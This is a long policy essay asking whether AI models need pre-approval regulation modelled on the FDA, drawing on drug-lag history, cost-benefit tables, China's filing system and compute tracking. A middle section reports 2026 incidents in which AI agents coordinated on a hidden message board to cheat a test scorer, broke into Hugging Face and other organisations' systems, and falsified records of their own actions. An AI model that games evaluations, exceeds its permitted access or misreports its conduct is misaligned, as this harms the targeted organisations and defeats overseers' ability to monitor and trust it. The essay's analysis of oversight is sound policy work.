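Wardell and his colleague Louis Lasagna compared when drugs reached patients in the United States and Britain. Time's *The Drug Lag* reported that of 180 new drugs introduced in the two countries in the decade from 1962, only 21 became available first in the United States alone. Alexander Schmidt, then the FDA's commissioner, conceded there was a lag.

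Beta blockers, which reduce the strain on the heart, are the standard example of the harm caused by the lag. According to Econlib, a free-market economics site, they became available to heart-attack patients in Europe in 1967 and in the United States in 1976. The FDA feared that long-term use might cause tumours and ordered lengthy animal studies. Critics estimated that the drugs would have saved at least 10,000 American lives a year.

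Trials later confirmed that some beta blockers prevent deaths after a heart attack, so the delay probably led to many deaths, but the total is very uncertain. Multiplying 10,000 by nine years would not give a reliable death toll. Wardell's version of the estimate concerned one beta blocker, practolol, which turned out to damage some patients' eyes and abdominal linings. Its British maker withdrew it from general use in the mid-1970s. Another beta blocker, propranolol, was on sale in the United States from 1968, and doctors could legally prescribe it for uses that the FDA had not yet approved.

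The AIDS protests of 1988 were unusual because the people harmed by delay knew it and could organise. In 1992 the FDA formally adopted accelerated approval, which lets a company sell a drug for a serious disease on the basis of a surrogate endpoint, such as a count of immune cells, while it runs further trials to confirm the benefit.

*Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval* followed 52 new cancer drugs that received accelerated approval between 2011 and 2020. The FDA later gave 33 of them traditional approval for their original use, 11 left the market for that use, and 8 kept their provisional status. The agency took later safety action on 36 of the 52, usually a new warning, but only two left the market for safety reasons. These figures show that a regulator who accepts weaker evidence at first must be willing to reverse its decisions later,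 but without a comparison group they don't show how many of the problems a slower process would have caught.

### Faster reviews and the harm found later

In 1992 Congress also passed the Prescription Drug User Fee Act, which required drug companies to pay fees for the review of their applications. The FDA used the money to hire reviewers and agreed to meet deadlines. Approval times fell from 24.2 months in 1991 to 14.2 months in 2002. In *Assessing the Impacts of the Prescription Drug User Fee Acts*, Berndt, Gottschalk and colleagues attribute about two-thirds of that fall to the fees. By the 2010s the FDA usually approved new drugs before its European counterpart did, so requiring approval did not make the lag unavoidable.

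Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2008), in *Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA*, estimated that faster review had been worth $14 billion to $31 billion to patients and companies. But they also calculated that the drugs later withdrawn for safety reasons had caused the loss of at most 55,600 years of life.

That second figure depends heavily on Vioxx, a painkiller that the FDA approved in 1999 and its maker, Merck, withdrew in 2004 because it raised the risk of heart attacks. Philipson and colleagues counted 1,349 deaths, using reports that doctors, patients and companies sent to the FDA. Most people who suffer side effects never file one. Researchers who instead studied the medical records of a large Californian health provider estimated that Vioxx caused 88,000 to 140,000 serious heart attacks nationwide. If 44% were fatal, 38,720 to 61,600 people died. An FDA official dismissed this estimate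 as a mathematical model built on assumptions.

At the higher death toll and the same range of values for a year of life, Vioxx alone caused losses worth $32 billion to $232 billion. Even the bottom of that range exceeds the largest estimate of the total gains from faster review, so a single mistake about a popular product can outweigh years of good decisions.

Reviewers who spent longer on the original Vioxx file might still have missed the danger, because much of the evidence about heart attacks came from trials that reported after the drug was on sale. Vioxx is therefore a stronger argument for careful monitoring after approval than for a longer wait before it.

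Safety problems with medicines often emerge late. *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics* (Downing et al., 2017) examined 222 new medicines that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010 and tracked them until February 2017. It found that 32% had a safety event, meaning a withdrawal, a prominent new warning on the label or a public safety notice. Only three were withdrawn. The first event came a median of 4.2 years after approval, according to Healio (2017), a medical news site. That is three to five times as long as an AI model often stays in use, so an AI regulator could not rely on monitoring this slow.

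Medicines that the FDA reviewed in under 200 days had less than half as many safety events as the others. Those it approved close to its deadline had more safety events. The FDA probably approves easy cases quickly, and officials facing a deadline may rush the difficult ones, but an observational study can't prove either explanation. A law that gave an AI agency a short deadline would need to specify what happens if the evidence is still unclear on the last day.

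Regulators can sometimes save time without accepting weaker evidence. *Peltzman Revisited* estimates that the accelerated approval of Covid-19 vaccines in 2020 had unprecedented net benefits for people's health and the wider economy. Companies still tested the first vaccines on tens of thousands of volunteers, but they built up production during the trials instead of waiting for the results. Testing an AI model during training could save time in the same way.

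### How strict the standard should be

The FDA generally asks for a trial that a useless drug would have only a 2.5% chance of passing. Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019), in *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, asked whether one threshold suits every disease. They weighted the two possible errors, approving a useless drug and rejecting an effective one, by how much death and disability the disease causes and how much harm side effects might do. They then looked for the trial design with the lowest expected harm to patients.

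For pancreatic cancer, which is usually fatal and had no effective treatment, the best threshold was between 23.9% and 27.8%. For prostate cancer, which is less deadly, it was between 1.2% and 1.5%, stricter than the FDA's usual standard. An earlier version of the study, *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* (Montazerhodjat and Lo, 2015), put the best threshold at 16.6% for cirrhosis of the liver and 8.1% for heart disease caused by high blood pressure.

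A simple calculation shows why the answer varies so much. Suppose a trial has an 80% chance of passing a useful drug and a 2.5% chance of passing a useless one. If the regulator accepts a 25% chance of passing a useless drug, with a trial of the same size, the chance of passing a useful one rises to about 98%. Out of 1,000 useless drugs, 225 more would pass, and out of 1,000 useful drugs, about 183 fewer would fail. If there are as many useful drugs as useless ones, the looser rule is better whenever rejecting a useful drug does at least 1.23 times as much harm as approving a useless one, as it easily does for a dying patient with no alternative.

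The same reasoning suggests that an AI regulator should consider what people would use in the meantime and how many people the decision affects. Most customers waiting for a new model already have its predecessor, so they resemble patients with a good existing treatment more than patients with none. Montazerhodjat and Lo argue that a drug for 100,000 patients needs a larger trial than a drug for 10,000, which implies that a model for hundreds of millions of users needs more testing than one for a few hospitals.

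### Pricing the delay of a model

A review is worth the delay if the reduction in the probability of harm, multiplied by the size of the harm, exceeds the benefit lost by waiting. Nobody has reliable estimates of these quantities for AI, so the figures here are illustrative.

Suppose delaying a model for three months costs society $3 billion. Because customers can keep using older models, this cost includes only the extra value the new one would have provided. For comparison, $3 billion is about 18% of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026. The table shows how many percentage points a review would have to cut from the probability of a disaster to justify the delay.

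| Delay and its assumed cost | Disaster costing $1 billion | Disaster costing $100 billion | Disaster costing $10 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month, $1 billion | 100 points | 1 point | 0.01 points |
| 3 months, $3 billion | Never worthwhile | 3 points | 0.03 points |
| 12 months, $12 billion | Never worthwhile | 12 points | 0.12 points |

A review lowers the probability of a disaster only if the model is dangerous, the tests reveal the danger, and somebody then prevents the harm. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of causing a disaster and a review would prevent 30% of such disasters. The review then lowers the probability by 0.3 percentage points. If the disaster would cost $10 trillion, that reduction is worth $30 billion, ten times the $3 billion cost of a three-month delay. If the disaster would cost $100 billion, the reduction is worth only $300 million, and the review does more harm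 than good.

The regulator's mistakes also raise the cost. If it wrongly kept one safe model in 20 off the market for another year, at a cost of $12 billion per model, the expected cost of the review would rise from $3 billion to $3.6 billion.

People who disagree about approval usually disagree about one of these inputs:

- **The benefit lost.** The critics who wrote *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* think that delaying a frontier model could slow progress across the whole economy, which would make $3 billion far too low. Delay could also increase some risks, for example by keeping a tool that finds software flaws from the people who defend hospital networks.
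- **The size of the harm.** Amodei fears damage of hundreds of billions of dollars from a swarm of hostile agents, and Hinton fears extinction. If the possible loss is large enough, almost any delay passes the test, and the calculation is then no help in choosing between one month and twelve.
- **The fall in probability.** Carpenter and Ezell doubt that anyone has established indicators of catastrophic risk, and a model that recognises a test can make the results misleading. This input has the least evidence behind it, yet it decides whether a review of any length achieves anything.

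The calculation also adds together losses that fall on different people. A developer and its customers bear most of the losses from waiting, while a disaster could hurt people who never used the model.

### How long a review would take, and with what staff

A drug company waits about 16 months on average for the FDA's review, roughly a tenth of the 13 or so years that a new drug typically sells before cheap copies arrive. The 30 days in the White House's voluntary framework would take up a similar share of an AI model's life, and a 90-day review would take up two to three times that share.

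This comparison overstates the loss to developers if they all have to wait equally long. The better models that would make a product obsolete also arrive later, so each product can still earn money for about as long as before. Society's loss is that people always use models some months older than the ones they could have had.

The length of the wait also depends on how many people the regulator employs. CAISI, the American testing office, had about 30 staff in 2026. Britain's AI Security Institute had more than 100 technical staff and about £66 million a year in 2025, though developers gave it access to their models voluntarily.

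A rough calculation supports Stein's view that an AI regulator would need fewer staff than the FDA. Between 12 August and 30 September 2026, four developers released or announced five major models, a pace of about 37 a year. If each review took ten specialists three months, the agency would need about 93 specialists. That is three times CAISI's entire staff but close to the number of technical staff at the British institute. Reviewing updates, inspecting companies and monitoring released models would require more staff.

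Understaffing such an agency would cost more than it saved. If a three-month delay costs $3 billion, each day costs about $33 million. The most generous proposal for CAISI, $155 million a year, would pay for itself if it shortened the review of a single model by five days. The FDA's experience after 1992 suggests that extra money can speed up reviews, although a regulator that depends on fees from the companies it judges may become too friendly to them.

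### Whether approval protects large companies

Critics of an approval agency argue that the cost of applying burdens small companies most. For drugs, that cost grew quickly. Seidman reports that the company Parke-Davis submitted 27 pages for one product in 1938 and about 72,000 pages, in 167 volumes, for another in 1968. Grabowski and Vernon found in *Consumer Protection Regulation in Ethical Drugs* that innovation became more concentrated in large multinational companies as regulation made new drugs more expensive and risky. Thomas later found that the 1962 law reduced innovation more among small companies than among large ones.

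Some economists treat such results as evidence of capture, in which a regulator serves the industry it is supposed to control. Carpenter (2004), in *Protection without Capture*, disputes that inference. In his mathematical model, the regulator favours no company, but large, established companies still do better.

In Carpenter's model, the regulator watches a stream of test results in which a product's true danger is mixed with chance. Waiting brings more information, but each additional week teaches it less than the one before. Because withdrawing an approved product damages its reputation, the regulator approves only when the benefit outweighs both the apparent danger and the value of waiting to learn more. Established companies then gain in three ways:

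- The regulator knows more about a company that has submitted many products, so it needs less time to judge the next one. This holds even if the company's safety record is worse than average.
- Organised patients press hard for the first treatment for a disease and less hard for the next. The first company to apply therefore gets a quicker decision, even if a later product is better.
- A delay that a large company can absorb may bankrupt a start-up.

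Evidence from real drugs fits the model. Carpenter cites Olson's study of drugs the FDA approved from 1990 to 1992, which found that companies with more employees, research spending and applications got faster decisions. A 1995 report by the US General Accounting Office also found shorter reviews for companies that applied more often. Neither result shows whether the FDA was captured, because a neutral regulator would produce the same pattern.

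For medical devices, by contrast, Ariel Stern (2017) found in *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* that the first high-risk device of its kind spent about 34% longer in review than those that followed, and that small companies were less likely to be the pioneers. Reviews became much shorter once the FDA published clear guidelines for a type of device. Whether approval favours pioneers or followers therefore depends partly on how well applicants know the rules.

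Requiring approval has not shut small companies out of medicine. Small biotechnology firms discover many new drugs, although they often sell the rights to a larger company before the final, most expensive trials. The FDA also waives the application fee, about $4.7 million in the 2026 fiscal year, for a qualifying small company's first drug.

An AI law could go further and exempt most small developers. California's vetoed SB 1047 would have covered new models that used more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million to train. A $10 million application would add less than 10% to a budget of that size, which is unlikely to keep a company out of the market. A six-month wait could matter much more to a start-up that has spent most of its money on training and has no older model to sell. Equal deadlines, published tests and a faster first review for newcomers would reduce that disadvantage,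 but a company with other products would still find it easier to wait.

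## Whether approval would slow the race or move it inside laboratories and abroad

An approval rule that applied only at public release would not have covered the most serious known AI accident of 2026. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal cybersecurity test. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), most of the attack came from a research model that the company had never meant to release.

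On 8 July, the day Axios reported that officials had approved a broad launch of GPT-5.6, agents in OpenAI's tests set up the hidden message board from which they later organised the attack. The officials' review did not cover the research model, because it was not a product.

### The incidents of 2026

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes a hack that AI agents coordinated over several days. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research spent a total of six days at OpenAI investigating the agents' behavior. In a summary with the same title, Greenblatt (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately used a message board to help one another cheat, and about 700 of them joined the hack. GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for roughly 5% of the activity.

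The agents most often attacked Hugging Face to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it. They had found a general way to cheat within hours, but wrongly believed the scorer would disqualify them for using it. Some falsified the record of their own actions in more than 7% of the transcripts the investigators had, though every case the investigators saw was a crude trial run. The agents rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people.

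OpenAI and the investigators agreed that the investigation would cover only the agents' behaviour, almost entirely between 7 and 13 July. It didn't assess OpenAI's safeguards or check the company's own report. METR took no payment for the work.

OpenAI had several chances to stop the agents earlier. The agents began leaving each other messages during training in May, and one team noticed late that month, but the managers who handled a related security problem in July did not understand its significance. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded from OpenAI's technical report that the company had missed or failed to act on several warnings. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, four days before OpenAI traced it to its own agents.

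That discovery led Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the search found Claude models had entered the systems of three organisations, the first in April. Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a mistake by the company and a contractor had left them connected. Anthropic managed to reach two of the organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

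The three models reacted differently to signs that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 carried on. Claude Mythos 5 considered that the targets might be real, then concluded again that it was in a simulation. A newer research model stopped, but only after it had broken into a company. Anthropic is cautiously encouraged by this pattern, though the evidence comes from three accidents rather than a controlled experiment.

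Anthropic thinks its accidents were closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment. OpenAI concluded that its accident was as much a failure of alignment as of security, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* (2026). The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reported that METR has documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies and wants independent researchers to investigate the most serious ones.

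Both companies ran these tests without some of the safeguards they put on released products, to measure what the models could do. Anthropic says its usual safeguards would have blocked the behaviour, and OpenAI's technical report makes a similar claim about detecting it. If they are right, a regulator could have tested the finished products, safeguards included, and found nothing wrong.

Existing law only partly covers models that laboratories use internally. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to comply with the Californian and European rules. The framework applies to models OpenAI has released, but only "in some cases" to models it uses internally, where the concern is that a model might evade oversight.

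### AI that helps to build AI

Internal use also matters because a developer can use an unreleased model to help build the next one. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company adopted in May. In September, it said Claude had "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February.

Neither figure measures how much faster research has become. A programmer who accepts twice as much code may not make twice as many discoveries, and Anthropic used its own models to judge which work Claude had led. OpenAI claimed in September to have built an "automated research intern", but people had to intervene in more than half of its successful tasks lasting four to eight hours, according to Help Net Security. In a July study by Kirgis and colleagues, AI agents did all the engineering for two unpublished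 research questions, but the scientists who had posed them rejected both results.

METR has since produced a more independent estimate, finding in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, according to Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving*. The estimate covers only one developer, and Amodei says that models still cannot build their successors without people, though he thinks they may be able to soon. In a September paper, researchers including some from OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft gave a similar warning and urged governments to find out quickly what was happening inside the companies, as Mowshowitz reported in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*.

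If METR's estimate is about right, a release rule could delay customers' access to a model without slowing the race. Suppose a regulator delays a model's release for 90 days while its developer uses it for research. At twice the normal speed, the developer would do work in that time that would take 180 days without the model. Officials and customers would know less about the most advanced AI than they do now, because more of it would be in use only inside companies.

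The Observer article that compared AI to medicines accepts this result, since it argues for controlling releases without slowing research. But a release rule would probably slow research a little, because developers such as Anthropic depend on sales of new models to pay for computing power. Developers with large cash reserves could withstand the delay more easily.

Amodei proposes requiring developers to wait before they use a new model to help build its successors. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait, although he recommends 60 to 90 days. The resulting delay depends on how much the new model speeds up research. If it makes research s times as fast as the old model did, a wait of w days sets the developer back by w × (1 − 1/s) days.

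| Speed of research with the new model, compared with the old one | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 times | 2.3 days lost | 10 days lost | 15 days lost |
| 2 times | 7 days lost | 30 days lost | 45 days lost |
| 5 times | 11 days lost | 48 days lost | 72 days lost |

The wait barely delays a developer while AI contributes little to research, but delays it more as the feedback gets stronger, which is when slowing development would be most useful. Even then, the developer never loses more time than the wait itself. If each generation of models took only a few weeks to build, 14 days would be a large share of that time, but a developer that took six months would hardly notice. Someone would also have to check which model the researchers were using, because the old and new versions run on the same computers.

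### Permission before training or internal use

Under drug law, a company needs permission to begin human trials but not for earlier work, because a molecule in a laboratory seldom harms anyone outside. An AI model that can reach the internet may harm outsiders while still in training, so the equivalent of the first human trial may come before employees use the model for ordinary work.

*Certified Safe* and the Sanders-Casar bill would both require permission before a company develops an advanced model. Amodei moved towards them in November, when he proposed a law that would make companies assess risks to alignment, monitoring and security before training a new frontier model or using it internally. According to Mathur in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, regulators could block internal training and use as well as commercial release. His proposal goes well beyond the draft bill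 that Anthropic showed to lawmakers in October, which required a judge to find an imminent danger.

In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, OpenAI wrote that "structured safety documentation should be required" before any frontier reinforcement-learning run continues. Ideally, this documentation would be a full safety case. Safety cases normally concern whether to deploy a system, as Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) explain in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, but OpenAI would extend them to systems still in training. It calls such safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes that new abilities make them hard to write as rigorously as those for aircraft or nuclear plants.

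The guidelines describe an internal approval process in some detail, according to 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report:

1. The training team documents how it will align the model, contain it and monitor it.
2. Someone from another team writes a dissent that looks for holes in the argument and gives a separate estimate of the risk. The training team must reply.
3. Senior leaders, including the chief scientist and the head of safety, review the case. Any one of them can veto the run.
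4. If nobody responds to a high-priority safety alert in time, training stops automatically.
5. After a serious incident, the company investigates the cause and publishes what it finds.

This is close to Carpenter and Ezell's definition of approval regulation because it requires evidence and includes a veto, but the company is both applicant and regulator. The executives who hold the veto also want the next model to succeed. OpenAI plans to give auditors enough access to verify the case, but the reported guidelines do not give them a veto. The guidelines still show that a developer can produce the file a regulator would need. OpenAI now requires safety reviews between stages, including one before a model moves from research to internal use.

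The next table compares these barriers with what happened at OpenAI in July.

| Barrier | Example | Who could refuse | Would it have applied to the model behind most of the attack? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before a large training run | *Certified Safe*, Amodei's proposed law | A regulator | Probably, but the model had not yet shown the behaviour |
| Before reinforcement learning starts or continues | OpenAI's guidelines | Senior OpenAI staff | Yes, and training records could have revealed the problem |
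| Before employees use the model for work | Amodei's proposed law | A regulator | Probably not, because the company was still testing it |
| Before the model helps to build its successors | Anthropic's 14-day wait | Nobody, as the wait simply expires | No |
| Before public release | A rule modelled only on the FDA's approval of sales | A regulator | No |

A single decision before training would have missed the most useful evidence. OpenAI found afterwards that unauthorised messages and attempts to probe its systems had become more common as training went on. A regulator would have needed access to records of this behaviour during training and the power to stop the run. That is closer to the FDA's clinical hold than to its decision on a finished drug.

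OpenAI said publicly in August that tighter security had caused significant costs and delays to frontier research. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power the monitored models use, and that staff must pause an activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. A regulator that took weeks to answer could not run such a system, but it could approve the monitoring plan, inspect the records and punish a company that ignored its own alerts.

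Only careful developers bear these burdens, so OpenAI wants its rivals to accept them too. In *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, it complained that it makes important safety decisions without knowing whether other developers follow comparable standards. It took up Pachocki's idea of shared capability thresholds, which developers could pass only after showing that their safeguards were sufficient. At the first threshold, they would mainly have to show that people can reliably monitor the model.

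OpenAI suggests measuring capability with perplexity alongside other tests. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) explains that perplexity reflects how accurately a model predicts the next piece of text. A lower score is better. Developers can measure it early in training, before a model has learned to act as an assistant, so it is suitable for a barrier inside the laboratory. But reinforcement learning can make a model much better at long tasks such as hacking without making it much better at predicting text. A perplexity threshold on its own might have given little warning of the July attack.

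Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a joint standards body by early 2027, according to Mowshowitz. It could work out the measurements, but it would have no power over developers that stayed outside, including some in China.

### China's approval before public release

China already checks many AI services before the public can use them. Rules in force since August 2023 cover generative AI services offered to the public in mainland China. A provider whose service could influence public opinion or mobilise people must carry out a security assessment and file details of its algorithm with the authorities. In practice, the provider tests its model and sends the results to the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. Provincial officials then run their own tests, and the national office makes the final decision.

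A technical standard from 2024 sets numerical targets for the assessment. The company needs a bank of at least 2,000 questions to test its model's output. It also needs another bank of at least 500 questions that the model should refuse, such as requests for prohibited political content, and the model must refuse at least 95% of a sample of them. The model must also answer at least 95% of a sample of harmless questions on sensitive subjects, which discourages companies from making a model refuse everything in order to pass. The standard lists 31 risks, mostly concerning illegal content, discrimination, commercial violations and people's rights. The test is far more exact than anything American law requires, but it would do little to show whether a swarm of agents might attack another company.

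The regulator had registered 302 services by the end of 2024, 238 of them in that year. The wait could be long at first. Baidu presented its Ernie chatbot in March 2023 but could not open it to everyone until the end of August, when the first approvals were granted. An employee of a start-up in Hangzhou told the *Financial Times* in 2024 that its model had failed the first time for unclear reasons, and that the process took months.

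These cases show that the system delayed releases, but not that it slowed Chinese developers' research. It might not have, because the rules exempt organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. A company can therefore train a model, use it internally and improve it while officials review the previous version. American limits on chip exports have also held Chinese developers back, so nobody can measure the filing system's effect from the gap between Chinese and American AI.

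### Models that anyone can download

Estimates differ on how far other models trail the leading American ones. Amodei, who has a commercial interest in the comparison, puts Chinese models generally six to 12 months behind American ones. Epoch AI puts freely downloadable models, many of which are Chinese, about four months behind the best closed ones. The two estimates cover different groups of models, and benchmark scores can make a model look closer to the leaders than it is in practical work.

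On either estimate, an American refusal to approve a model would delay the spread of its abilities by months. If an agency kept a model off the market because it was too good at hacking, a downloadable model with similar abilities might appear within a year. OpenAI wrote that many other models, including open ones, would "soon reach comparable capabilities" to those its agents showed in July. The delay is still useful if people use it to repair vulnerable software, but much less useful against a danger that nobody can fix in advance.

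Delaying releases in the United States might also slow the developers trying to catch up. OpenAI and Anthropic have accused Chinese developers of training their models on the answers of American ones, a technique called distillation. A release rule would hold back developers that rely heavily on distillation, because they could not copy answers from an unreleased model. Developers that do their own research would gain on the leaders during the wait. The size of each effect is unknown.

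Chinese commentators have treated American calls for pacing as an attempt to keep China behind. Amodei's plan is easy to read that way because he wants to keep restricting China's access to advanced chips while asking its government to accept limits. Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains why we must slow the pace* notes that he also recognises how hard it would be to verify whether an authoritarian state was keeping an agreement. In the Associated Press's *The problem with slowing down AI*, Sandra Wachter, a professor at the Oxford Internet Institute, says the necessary international cooperation is "highly unrealistic" in the current state of the world.

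After Trump met Xi Jinping in September, the United States announced a channel with China for reporting AI incidents and a dialogue on advanced AI, with the next exchange due by November, according to Axios and Reuters. The announcement set no limit on training or release. The incident channel could still matter to a later agreement, since each side would learn whether the other was having the same accidents. In the assurance game, such information can make restraint easier.

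### Whether strict rules drive work abroad

Medicines have long been strictly regulated, and some of the industry's work has moved to other countries. After 1962 companies often launched drugs in Europe first, and American biotechnology firms now run many first trials in Australia, where most trials can begin once an ethics committee has approved them and the company has notified the regulator.

But the drug companies' foreign trials still had to satisfy the FDA, because the companies wanted to sell in the United States, the largest market for medicines. The agency accepts foreign results if researchers follow proper methods and its inspectors can check the data. A company that has paid for one large trial has little reason to run a weaker one for another country.

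Other governments also became stricter. In 1965 the European Economic Community, the forerunner of the European Union, told its members to require authorisation before a medicine went on sale, and to refuse authorisation if the medicine was harmful or its effect unproven. West Germany's law requiring proof of effectiveness came into force only in 1978. In 1990 regulators and companies from Europe, the United States and Japan began to write common technical requirements for testing drugs.

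American influence was only one cause of this. Thalidomide had injured thousands of European children, and their governments would probably have tightened the law whatever the FDA did. The FDA changed too, speeding up its reviews until it was usually ahead of its European counterpart. So the record contradicts the prediction that countries must compete by weakening their rules, but it doesn't prove that others will copy whichever country acts first.

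The legal scholar Anu Bradford calls a related pattern the "Brussels effect", in which companies follow European rules worldwide because Europe is a large market and separate versions of a product would cost too much. An American approval law could have a similar effect on AI services that run on a developer's own computers. A foreign developer that wanted American business customers would have to submit its model for approval, and the regulator could require training records, much as the FDA inspects trial sites overseas.

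That influence depends on being able to keep an unapproved product out of the American market. Border officials can seize pills, and insurers can refuse to pay for them. A downloadable model involves no shipment to seize and may have no seller. Its developer might earn nothing from American users and so lose nothing if a regulator refused approval. The government could forbid cloud companies and large businesses to run the model, which would keep it out of most hospitals and banks. But criminals would ignore the ban, and people in other countries could use the model to attack American computers.

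Controlling market access gives a regulator even less influence over models that a foreign developer never intends to sell. A state could train AI for its army or for research without anyone's approval. To influence such models, a regulator would need to control something the developer cannot do without.

### Tracking computing power

The most promising candidate is computing power. Training a model with 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in Californian law, would take about 32,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips 90 days, with each running at 40% of its theoretical speed of about 10¹⁵ operations a second. Newer chips are faster, so a developer would need fewer of them, but still thousands. A data centre of that size uses tens of megawatts of electricity and is hard to hide. Very few companies can make the most advanced chips, so governments would have only a few places to keep records.

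A law could require chip makers to record who buys chips in large quantities, and data centres to report any customer whose work passes a threshold. An agency could then compare those records and reports with applications for permission to train models. Wachter suggests going further and limiting AI companies' access to the electricity and water that data centres need. That would slow every use of AI, including harmless ones, but a government could do it without understanding the models.

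Tracking large training runs becomes less effective as training becomes more efficient. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months. At that rate, a model that needs 10²⁶ operations today would need about 1.25 × 10²⁵ two years later, an eighth of the threshold. The law could lower the threshold each year, but it would then cover more and smaller developers, whose data centres would be easier to hide. The first model to reach a new level of capability would usually still need an unusually large run, so tracking is better at delaying the leading developers than at stopping all those who follow.

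Foreign chips would limit it too. The United States can withhold its technology from a country that refuses inspections, but this gives that country a stronger reason to build its own supply, and smugglers can move chips in the meantime. An agreement with China would probably require each side to let the other count chips or inspect data centres, though both would want to protect military secrets.

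Records of computing power also reveal little about internal use. A meter can show that a data centre is busy, but not whether its chips are serving customers, testing a model or helping to design its successor. To enforce Amodei's waiting period, an inspector would have to see which model was running and for whom. Inside an American company, embedded evaluators could check this against the tamper-proof logs that OpenAI's guidelines require, but developers outside American jurisdiction would not have to let them in.
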